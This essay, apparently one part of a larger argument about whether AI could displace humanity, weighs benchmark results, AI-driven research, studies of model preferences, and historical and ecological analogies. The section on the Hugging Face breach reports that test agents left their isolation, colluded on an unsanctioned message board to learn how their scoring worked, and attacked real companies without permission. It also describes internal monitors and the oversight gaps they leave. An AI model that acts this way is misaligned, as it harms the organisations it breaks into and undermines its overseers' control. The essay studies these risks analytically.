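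At the launch, the best AI system scored about half a percent. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, and the gap between them comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it answers:

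| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. Its score here evidently depends more on what it can remember than on reasoning effort.

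It is debatable which score should be compared with the human one. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking two moves ago, so the adapter arguably gives the model something that every human participant had. OpenAI had already made this complaint in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. ARC Prize replies that a real artificial general intelligence should manage with visible notes alone, and it uses the Standard harness to compare developers. That is a sensible way to compare them, but the adapter score seems the better guide for premise 1, because the premise concerns what a system can do with its memory intact. On either view, the comparison that spread after the launch, of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, is unjustified because the two figures come from different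 harnesses. TNW admits that it also printed them side by side.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, which is more surprising than either score. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines, since a machine might solve a game only after far more trial and error. The remaining advantage of humans is that they cost less. Participants earned about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 for the whole set.

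ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and does not claim that Astra has it. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to paid work. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on a set of tasks. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

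P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a human expert and β describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the metric, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

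METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. A two-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean, as people often assume, that the agent works for two hours or can do whatever a person can do in that time. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and the person in the comparison is a newcomer, like a freelancer who has never seen the project. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

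By the spring of 2026, METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, a result that Anthropic quotes in *When AI builds itself*. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure longer horizons with the same tasks. Claims that a model has a horizon of days or weeks therefore extrapolate beyond the range where there is much evidence to support them.

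Equal doublings on METR's time-horizon chart may not represent equal progress at the lower end either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for machines rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

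In November 2026, METR published a new set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that are open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are both improving and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an article in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can quickly check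 whether an attempt succeeded.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that even the results on checkable tasks give the wrong impression. He tests forecasts that extend METR's trend against data OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. He finds that the tasks AI completes at these companies are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that between June and October 2026 the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than predicted. He leaves out most of the evidence from Anthropic, which had not released equally detailed data. But METR concedes his underlying point, that its tasks are much tidier than real work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

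### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems by expert mathematicians, covering most branches of modern mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI runs it, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. The 43 most difficult problems form Tier 4. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on this tier. Two of the 43 problems are public and the usual scores cover the other 41, so 98% would mean that Astra solved all but one. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

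There are two reasons for caution about FrontierMath scores. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so older results are not strictly comparable with newer ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* also discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch checked whether this access had helped an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the original Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not. Cheating would have produced a gap in the opposite direction, and this gap is small enough to be chance. A score of 98% also leaves hardly any room for a large difference between the two groups.

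Hardly any mathematician could solve problems across so many branches, so Astra probably exceeds every individual human on this measure. But FrontierMath consists of problems that somebody else has chosen and stated, with known answers, so it does not test another part of mathematics, which is deciding which problems deserve years of work.

### Who does the research at Anthropic

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires machines that can develop better machines. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own AI research its model Claude performs. It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, no human involvement. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's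 *AI is now building AI* reports that in August Claude had reached at least level 3 for more than 90% of the work and level 4 for 26%, up from under 1% in February.

"Leads" is a stronger word than the definition supports, since the human still sets the task and supervises it. To reach level 5, a system would have to notice a problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution, and put it into use by itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude does this. Anthropic compiled the figures from internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models do the rating, so the assessment was not independent.

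METR gave an outside view in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Figures in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) make the result less firm, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers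 are included.

In a poll, employees with access to the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were accurate and their productivity determined the rate of progress, progress should have more than doubled. They may overestimate how much the model helps them, or they may be producing a lot of work that adds little. The poll also concerned the newest model, while the 1.9 figure covers a whole year in which most staff had weaker ones.

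Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also relayed METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR nevertheless saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

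### Whether human-level intelligence has arrived

In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (February 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith argued that AI had more or less overtaken human intelligence. He points out that AI can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solve open problems in mathematics and earn top marks in graduate courses, and that most people can do none of these. He does not think it matters that machines think differently from people, since a submarine goes faster than any fish without paddling fins. Until now, he writes, people have had the upper hand over every other mind, as he has over his pet rabbit, but he compares living with AI to keeping a tiger.

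Smith is right that premise 1 concerns what a mind can do, not how it does it. But his examples are weaker than they look because they compare machines' best performances with those of the average person. Most people cannot win an Olympiad medal, but they can learn a new job over some months and remember what they learned the next year. Smith lists poor long-term memory and an inability to learn on the fly among the weaknesses that AI would eventually overcome. AI systems have since learned on the fly within a single game in ARC-AGI-3, which is much less than learning a job.

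In September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). He has argued for many years that language models do poorly on problems that differ enough from their training data, and that high benchmark scores conceal this. Astra's results on games it had never seen are evidence against the strong form of that claim, but the useless evaluations that models designed for METR support his view, since nobody can prepare for such a task by practising on thousands of similar ones with known answers.

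Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a more basic objection. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence* (2026), he told the French magazine Alliancy that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He usually argues that a system trained to predict text does not acquire the model of the world it would need to plan. But in ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote itself compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to come in what order, and planned from them. Those notes were a model of a world, though a tiny one with fixed rules. LeCun's objection could still hold for the physical world, where the rules are not fixed in advance and mistakes have serious consequences, but it no longer holds for language models in every setting.

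The evidence makes premise 1 hard to defend as stated. Machines now do much of what the premise reserves for humans, including much of the daily work of science, and they do some of it better than any person. Humans still have an advantage in choosing what is worth doing and in judging work that cannot be graded automatically, and both matter a great deal for running a civilisation. It is uncertain how long this advantage will last. The tests that would measure it are only a few weeks old, and older tests kept becoming too easy for the machines.

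### How models weigh human interests

Premise 4 depends partly on what machines favour when they have to choose. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested a mild form of this in *AI–AI bias* (2025). They borrowed the design from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They had several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and some with freely available weights, choose between paired descriptions of consumer products, scientific papers and films. A person had written one description in each pair and a language model the other. When GPT-4 had written the machine version, the models chose it about 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films.

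Some of that preference could arise because GPT-4 writes better descriptions. To allow for this, Laurito and colleagues gave the same kind of choice to 13 human research assistants, who chose the machine's text 36% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 58% for films. The gap between the models and the humans is therefore very large for products and modest for papers and films, though 13 people are too few to estimate the human rates precisely. The models were also not told who wrote each text, so they may just favor prose that resembles their own.

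Such a preference could still put people at a disadvantage. If companies use models to screen job applications, grant proposals or suppliers, anyone who writes without AI help could lose out, even though nobody intended it and the model has no view about humans. That would be a quiet form of displacement, but it doesn't support the idea that models want to displace humans.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues claimed something much stronger in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving some number of people from a fatal illness, and had them say which they preferred. The main set contained 500 outcomes, and the study covered 23 models. From the answers the researchers estimated a utility for each outcome, that is, a number for how much the model values it. They assumed that each utility varies a little from one occasion to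 the next, with mean μ and variance σ², so that the chance of preferring outcome x to outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In larger models the answers fitted such a scheme better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

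They then calculated exchange rates. For each kind of good they fitted a curve

U(N) = a + b · ln N

which gives the utility of N units, and looked for the quantities at which two goods came out equal. On this reckoning OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American lives. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some people. If models acted on values like these, premise 4 would look considerably more dangerous.

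However, the method can turn a faint preference into an extreme exchange rate. Suppose that two groups have the same slope b, but saving one person from the second group has a utility higher by d. The exchange rate is then e^(d/b). If b is 0.1, meaning that the number of people has little effect on the model's choices, a difference of 0.23 gives a rate of ten to one. Yet with a variance of 1 for each outcome, the same model would choose the second group only about 56% of the time when the numbers were equal. The exchange rate would suggest that the model values one group far more than the other, when its real fault is that it treats a hundred deaths much like ten. These values are invented and don't show that this happened with GPT-4o, but a reader who sees only the exchange rate cannot tell a strong preference between groups from a weak response to numbers.

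Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell raised a related problem in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They tested whether the values that researchers attribute to language models survive changes in the form of the question, and found that small changes could shift the answers a great deal. When they repeated the comparison of lives by nationality but let GPT-4o express no preference, an option missing from the original design, it mostly treated the lives as equal. Mazeika and colleagues had guarded against some such effects with steps such as reversing the order of the options and rewording the questions, so the answers are probably not just noise. But a person forced to choose between saving a Japanese and an American stranger will also name one, and we would not conclude that she places little value on the other's life.

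There is reasonable evidence that models favour text like their own, but the evidence that they hold settled values ranking machines above people is poor. Both studies used models that are now old, and answers to hypothetical questions may not predict how an agent behaves when it has real access to computers.

### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking skills, and nobody had given them permission to access a real company's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role four days later.

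*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR published in August, describes a test of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on a company. METR judged that their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers. This motive is less surprising given that developers train such systems by rewarding high scores.

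The 700 agents showed no sign of wanting to harm Hugging Face or people in general. The company was an obstacle between them and something they were trying to find out. They seriously damaged its security without needing to be hostile, although much of the public argument assumes that a dangerous machine must be. Theorists have long predicted that systems with almost any goal will seek access and resources as a means to it. The breach fits that prediction, but one narrow case cannot establish it.

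The breach is also relevant to premise 1. Large-scale cooperation is one of the abilities that supposedly set humans apart, and these agents organised it among hundreds of participants, against the intentions of the people who ran the test. The resemblance to human cooperation is limited, because the agents' cooperation lasted for days and served a single small purpose, while human institutions can last for centuries among people who disagree about nearly everything.

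On 30 July Anthropic disclosed further incidents, in which three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's staff had made the breaches possible by configuring the tests wrongly, but the models still carried them out. A safeguard that works only if nobody makes mistakes will not work for long.

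Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of how often agents attempt something the company does not want them to do. In August about 30,000 agents were at work on its most-used internal platform at any time, and an automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the billion decisions that Anthropic analysed that month. We cannot tell from the rate alone how many of these were dangerous and how many were harmless actions blocked by a cautious filter. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a person.

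People could still act on each discovery. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach. No agent prevented the pause. The incidents establish that present AI systems sometimes take serious unauthorised action without being hostile. They don't show machines holding on to power against human resistance, which an AI takeover would require, let alone displacing humanity as a whole. The 50 transcripts a week point to the other route to premise 4, in which people hand decisions over to machines. At Anthropic, machines now do much of the work and also most of the monitoring, because no human staff could read everything that 30,000 agents write.

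## What happened to species and peoples that lost dominance

According to Premise 5, a more capable rival destroys those who lose dominance to it. No machine has yet been such a rival, but humans have been many times, first to other human species and large animals and later, as colonisers, to one another. Some of these species and peoples died out, others survived in small numbers, and a few are now recovering. A past case is evidence about the human future only if its cause could recur with machines, so the causes matter more than how many survived.

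### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the closest parallel. They were another human species that evolved in Eurasia about 400,000 years ago, and they had large brains, sophisticated tools and probably some form of language. Modern humans settled Europe between about 55,000 and 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* puts the overlap in Europe at 2,600 to 7,000 years.

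*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) lists four groups of explanations for why the Neanderthals disappeared: competition with modern humans, small numbers, changes in the environment, and absorption through interbreeding. The disappearance looks like an example of premise 5, but competition is only one possible explanation, and several could be true at once.

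Nobody has found evidence of a massacre of Neanderthals. A young Neanderthal man from Saint-Césaire in France had a skull fracture from a sharp implement, and an older man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a stab wound on a rib. But Live Science reports that there is no way to tell whether modern humans or other Neanderthals attacked them. Geneticists have also found no signs that diseases brought by modern humans killed off the Neanderthals.

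Neanderthals might have died out simply because there were so few of them. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) modelled Neanderthals who matched modern humans in cognition, social life and culture and faced no competition from them. Such a population might still have died out from inbreeding, chance fluctuations in births and deaths, and Allee effects, such as the difficulty of finding mates in a very small population. The archaeologist April Nowell told Live Science that a fall of only 1.5% in infant survival could have led to extinction within 2,000 years.

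New findings weaken the inbreeding part of this explanation. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, recovered DNA from 27 late Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. The best-preserved genome, from an individual who lived about 45,000 years ago, lacks the long stretches of identical DNA that the children of close relatives inherit. Harmful mutations had not increased from earlier to later Neanderthals either. Only five Neanderthal genomes of this quality exist, so researchers could have missed a modest increase, but steady genetic decay no longer looks like the main cause.

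The population did shrink, though. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) reconstructs the population's history from mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child. One lineage replaced most of the others about 65,000 years ago, and the breeding population fell rapidly after about 45,000 years ago, reaching its low around 42,000 years ago. Cosimo Posth, the study's senior author, suggests in Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'* that low genetic diversity left the last Neanderthals less able to survive climatic changes and other disruptions. This is compatible with the Belgian genomes, because a population can have little diversity without its genes getting steadily worse. But the fall coincides with the spread of modern humans, so the cause cannot be determined from timing alone.

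Explanations based on climate face the same difficulty. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) estimates that the area with a climate suited to Neanderthals was small when they disappeared. It had been about as small around 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they survived both times. The obvious difference the last time was the arrival of modern humans. In Iberia, however, the decline may have begun before modern humans arrived. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) simulated the populations there and found that Neanderthals lived mainly in coastal refuges and were already declining by then, probably because of a severe cold phase.

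Amadei and colleagues offer the gentlest explanation. In their model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal communities and have children there, and neither species has any advantage. In simplified form, if the newcomers make up a fraction m of the breeding population each time, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool after k arrivals is

(1 − m)^k

If each arrival of modern humans replaces 1% of a Neanderthal population's gene pool, the Neanderthal share falls to half after 69 arrivals and to 5% after about 300. At one arrival every 50 years, 300 arrivals would take 15,000 years, within the 10,000 to 30,000 years that Amadei and colleagues calculate for almost complete replacement. The Neanderthals would disappear as a distinct species without anyone killing them.

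Modern humans absorbed some Neanderthals through interbreeding, but probably not the whole species. If modern humans had kept joining Neanderthal communities, they should have left some DNA there. Scientists have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and none shows recent modern human ancestry. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia whose genomes are more than 40,000 years old had Neanderthal ancestry. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the children of mixed couples grew up mainly in modern human groups. A little Neanderthal DNA survives in every present-day population that geneticists have studied. Humans could not survive in this way alongside machines, because the two cannot interbreed.

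Modern humans probably helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction, but the species was already at risk of dying out. This supports premise 5 only weakly, because there were just a few thousand Neanderthals, and a population that small is in far more danger from bad luck or a slight fall in infant survival than a population of eight billion.

### Competitive exclusion

The competition hypothesis relies on the ecological principle that two species cannot coexist in a uniform environment if they occupy the same niche, meaning the set of conditions and resources that a species lives on. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same food, and one drove out the other. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) applies the principle to Neanderthals. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008),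 Banks, d'Errico and colleagues combined archaeological data with simulations of past climates and found that Neanderthals and modern humans used similar niches.

Ecologists usually describe competition with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. With H humans and M machines, they are

dH/dt = r_H · H · (1 − (H + αM) / K_H)

dM/dt = r_M · M · (1 − (M + βH) / K_M)

K_H and K_M are the carrying capacities, the numbers that each population would reach on its own. r_H and r_M are the rates at which each population grows when it is small and has no competitor. α is the effect of one machine on the humans, relative to the effect of one additional human. If a machine uses up a twentieth as much of what humans need as one human does, α is 0.05. β is the corresponding effect of one human on the machines.

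Suppose, for illustration, that the carrying capacities are 100 for humans and 1,000 for machines. When there are 1,000 machines and a handful of humans, the machines use as much of what humans need as 1,000α humans would. The humans can increase only if 1,000α is less than 100, so each machine must use less than a tenth of what one human needs. If β is above 10, however, humans who started far enough ahead could keep the machines out.

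With α at 0.05 and β at 0.5, the two populations settle at the point where neither grows:

H = (K_H − αK_M) / (1 − αβ) = (100 − 50) / 0.975 ≈ 51

The machine population settles near 974, while the human population falls by about half but persists indefinitely. If α is 0.15, the numerator becomes 100 − 150, which is negative, and humans die out. This can happen without any machine attacking anyone, as long as deaths outnumber births. If r_H were 2% a year, the last humans would decline by 1% a year, halving about every 70 years.

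Humans could also die out if each machine used no more resources than before. If α stays at 0.05 but the machines' carrying capacity rises from 1,000 to 10,000, perhaps because they build more power stations, the machines use as many resources as 500 humans would, and the human population again falls to zero.

Species can coexist if they use different resources, which ecologists call niche separation. Two species of finch can share an island if one eats large seeds and the other small ones, because this lowers both competition coefficients, α and β. Machines need electricity, metals and cooling, while humans need food, drinking water and breathable air, so their niches overlap much less than those of Neanderthals and modern humans did. They still compete for land, energy and fresh water, as when a solar farm replaces a wheat field. Species with similar niches sometimes coexist too. Many species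 of plankton live together on a few resources, possibly because conditions in the water change before any one species can drive out the rest.

The equations leave out much of what people would rely on, such as the ability to bargain, pass laws or switch the machines off. In the equations, the machines' carrying capacity also does not depend on humans, although today people build the machines and run their power stations. If machines helped people more than they hindered them, α would be negative. At −0.05, the humans in the example would settle near 146, compared with the 100 they could reach alone. The equations can therefore be used to work out when competition would be fatal, but not to predict whether humans and machines will compete.

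### Great apes and large animals

The survival of the gorillas in Russell's "gorilla problem" depends on humans, but neither they nor any other great ape species has died out in recorded history. The International Union for Conservation of Nature still lists all seven non-human great ape species as endangered or critically endangered. People hunt them for meat and clear their forests for farms and mines, and diseases such as Ebola have killed many gorillas and chimpanzees.

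Some gorilla populations are shrinking, while others are growing. There were about 316,000 western lowland gorillas in 2018, but their numbers were falling by about 2.7% a year, fast enough to halve them in 25 years. Grauer's gorilla, of the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, fell from about 17,000 in the mid-1990s to roughly 7,000 after years of war and mining. Mountain gorillas in the nearby Virunga volcanoes increased from about 250 in the early 1980s to 604 by 2016.

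Mountain gorillas are doing better than Grauer's gorillas because rangers guard them, vets treat them, and tourists pay a great deal to see them. They are no cleverer than Grauer's gorillas and have no more power over people. The gorilla problem is therefore a good illustration of permanent disempowerment, in which survival depends on what somebody else happens to want, but it is weak evidence for premise 5.

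Many other large animals died out. After people reached Australia, at least 50,000 years ago, most of its animals heavier than about 45 kilograms disappeared, including *Diprotodon*, a rhinoceros-sized relative of the wombat. North and South America lost roughly 70 to 80% of their genera of large mammals around the end of the last ice age. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost far fewer. The climate was also changing in the Americas, and researchers still disagree about how much of the loss hunting caused. New Zealand is a clearer case, because people arrived there in about the thirteenth century, when the climate was fairly stable. Within about two centuries they had exterminated all nine species of moa, which were large flightless birds.

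Hunters could have driven a species toward extinction without noticing. Suppose that births in a herd of 20,000 slow-breeding animals exceed natural deaths by 2% a year and hunters kill 3%. The herd shrinks by 1% a year, too little for any hunter to see, and after about 690 years only 20 animals are left. Species that bred quickly, or lived where hunters seldom went, had a much better chance of surviving.

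These extinctions fit premise 5 better than the gorillas do, and they show that a dominant species can destroy others without meaning to. Often the animals died out because people ate them, and machines have no reason to eat people. A closer parallel would be a machine economy that gradually took over farmland or polluted the air for its own purposes. Humans breed slowly, as the moa did, but they would notice their decline and could try to stop it.

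### Peoples under colonisation

In the colonial cases the winners were no more intelligent than the losers, which counts against a simple reading of premise 2, that dominance rests on intelligence. The Europeans who conquered the Americas had ocean-going ships, steel, guns, horses and local allies, and they carried diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. When Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, most of his army came from Tlaxcala and other peoples who had their own reasons to bring down the Aztecs. A machine might likewise take control without being much more intelligent than people, if it had comparable advantages and the help of human groups that expected to gain from its success. Superior intelligence without such advantages might not be enough to take control.

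The population of the Americas fell by perhaps 90% in the century and a half after 1492, though estimates of the population in 1492 range from under 10 million to over 100 million. Smallpox, measles and other diseases probably caused most of the deaths. War, enslavement, forced labour and hunger also killed many people and made the epidemics deadlier. The survivors lost most of their land and political independence, and many of their languages died out.

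Some peoples came close to disappearing. Within about thirty years of the first British settlement in Tasmania in 1803, settlers and soldiers had killed or driven out most of the Aboriginal population, and disease had killed many others. Thousands of Tasmanians today have Aboriginal ancestors, many of whom were women who had children with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait. For many years, writers wrongly described Truganini, who died in 1876, as the last of her people.

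Other populations recovered. The Māori population fell from perhaps 100,000 in 1769 to about 42,000 in 1896, but nearly 900,000 people identified as Māori in New Zealand's 2023 census. The United States counted about 250,000 Native Americans in 1900, while 9.7 million people in the 2020 census identified as wholly or partly Native American or Alaska Native. Changes in how people identify themselves and how officials count them explain part of that growth.

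Colonised peoples survived partly because the colonisers wanted workers, trading partners, converts and spouses, and partly because some colonisers thought it wrong to kill them. They could also learn from their conquerors. Māori have used the Treaty of Waitangi, signed in 1840, to win compensation for land through New Zealand's own legal institutions. A few countries caught up in time to resist conquest, as Ethiopia did when it bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. People could catch up with machines this way only if the machines' advantage came from something people could buy or learn, and they cannot buy a brain that runs a hundred times as fast.

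### Counting how species get along

A critic of premise 5 can object that these cases are a biased sample. Humans deal in some way with an enormous number of species, and most of these relationships are not catastrophic. According to this argument, agents with conflicting goals usually end up in one of three arrangements:

- **Mutualism**, in which both benefit. People could wipe out bees but have every reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away.
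- **Avoidance**, in which staying out of the way is cheaper than fighting. A swimmer who sees a jellyfish moves away and doesn't set out to exterminate jellyfish. Criminal gangs often divide up territory because the closer one gang comes to destroying another, the more desperately its remaining members fight back.
- **Indifference**, in which the stronger party pays no attention to the weaker, as people ignore most plankton.

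According to the argument, indifference can kill, as it has killed many rainforest species, but misaligned machines would probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, because these outcomes are much more common in nature.

That last step doesn't follow, because most of the species counted hardly compete with humans. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 species have little to do with people, and 1% of these die out. The other 50 are large animals living on land that people want, and 40% of these die out. The overall rate is about 3%, but the relevant rate for a species in the second group is 40%. These figures are invented, but they show why the choice of comparison matters more than the number of species counted.

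In their relationship to machines, humans would resemble the second group more than plankton. They live on every continent, use a large share of the land, fresh water and energy, and could switch machines off or build rivals to them. They might also resemble bees, since machines currently depend on human work. Few of the cases are comparable, and those few suggest different outcomes. A list of today's relationships also omits the species that humans have already exterminated, such as the moa.

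The critic's second claim is that greater capability would not change the odds. A more capable machine could kill people more easily, but it could also avoid them or cooperate with them more easily. A civilisation that learned to kill whole schools of jellyfish at once could also give each diver a device to deal with the few she met. Humans might trade with ants, which could inspect narrow pipes for them, if the two could talk to each other, and machines can talk to us. The critic concludes that unless there is some further reason to expect hostility, we should expect the same mixture of outcomes as in the past.

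The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose that eliminating a rival takes 100 units of effort and frees resources worth 20, while avoiding it takes 10. The stronger party does better to avoid the rival, because elimination would leave it 80 units worse off and avoidance only 10. Now suppose greater capability cuts the effort for both options to a tenth. Elimination then brings a net gain of 10, while avoidance still takes 1, so elimination becomes the better choice even though the effort for both fell in the same proportion. Greater capability can also favor avoidance. If machines could get all the energy they needed from space, the resources that humans hold might be worth less to them than the effort of taking them.

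Blue whales were too fast and powerful for sailing crews, who mostly left them alone. Steamships and explosive harpoons changed that in the late nineteenth century, and whalers killed more than 300,000 blue whales in the Southern Hemisphere in the twentieth century. Humans' ability to catch whales had changed much more than what they wanted from them. The killing largely stopped after governments agreed to protect the species in the 1960s, when very few were left.

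Greater capability can also weaken mutualism, because a partner is safe only while it is harder to replace than to keep. People needed horses until engines did their work more cheaply. Communication doesn't guarantee fair cooperation either. The United States could talk to Native American nations and signed hundreds of treaties with them, but it broke many. If machines did keep humans around, they might keep them much as people keep pets. Smith observes that people generally choose pets smaller and weaker than themselves, which they can train and, if necessary, restrain. This would prevent extinction, whether or not a domesticated humanity counts as having survived.

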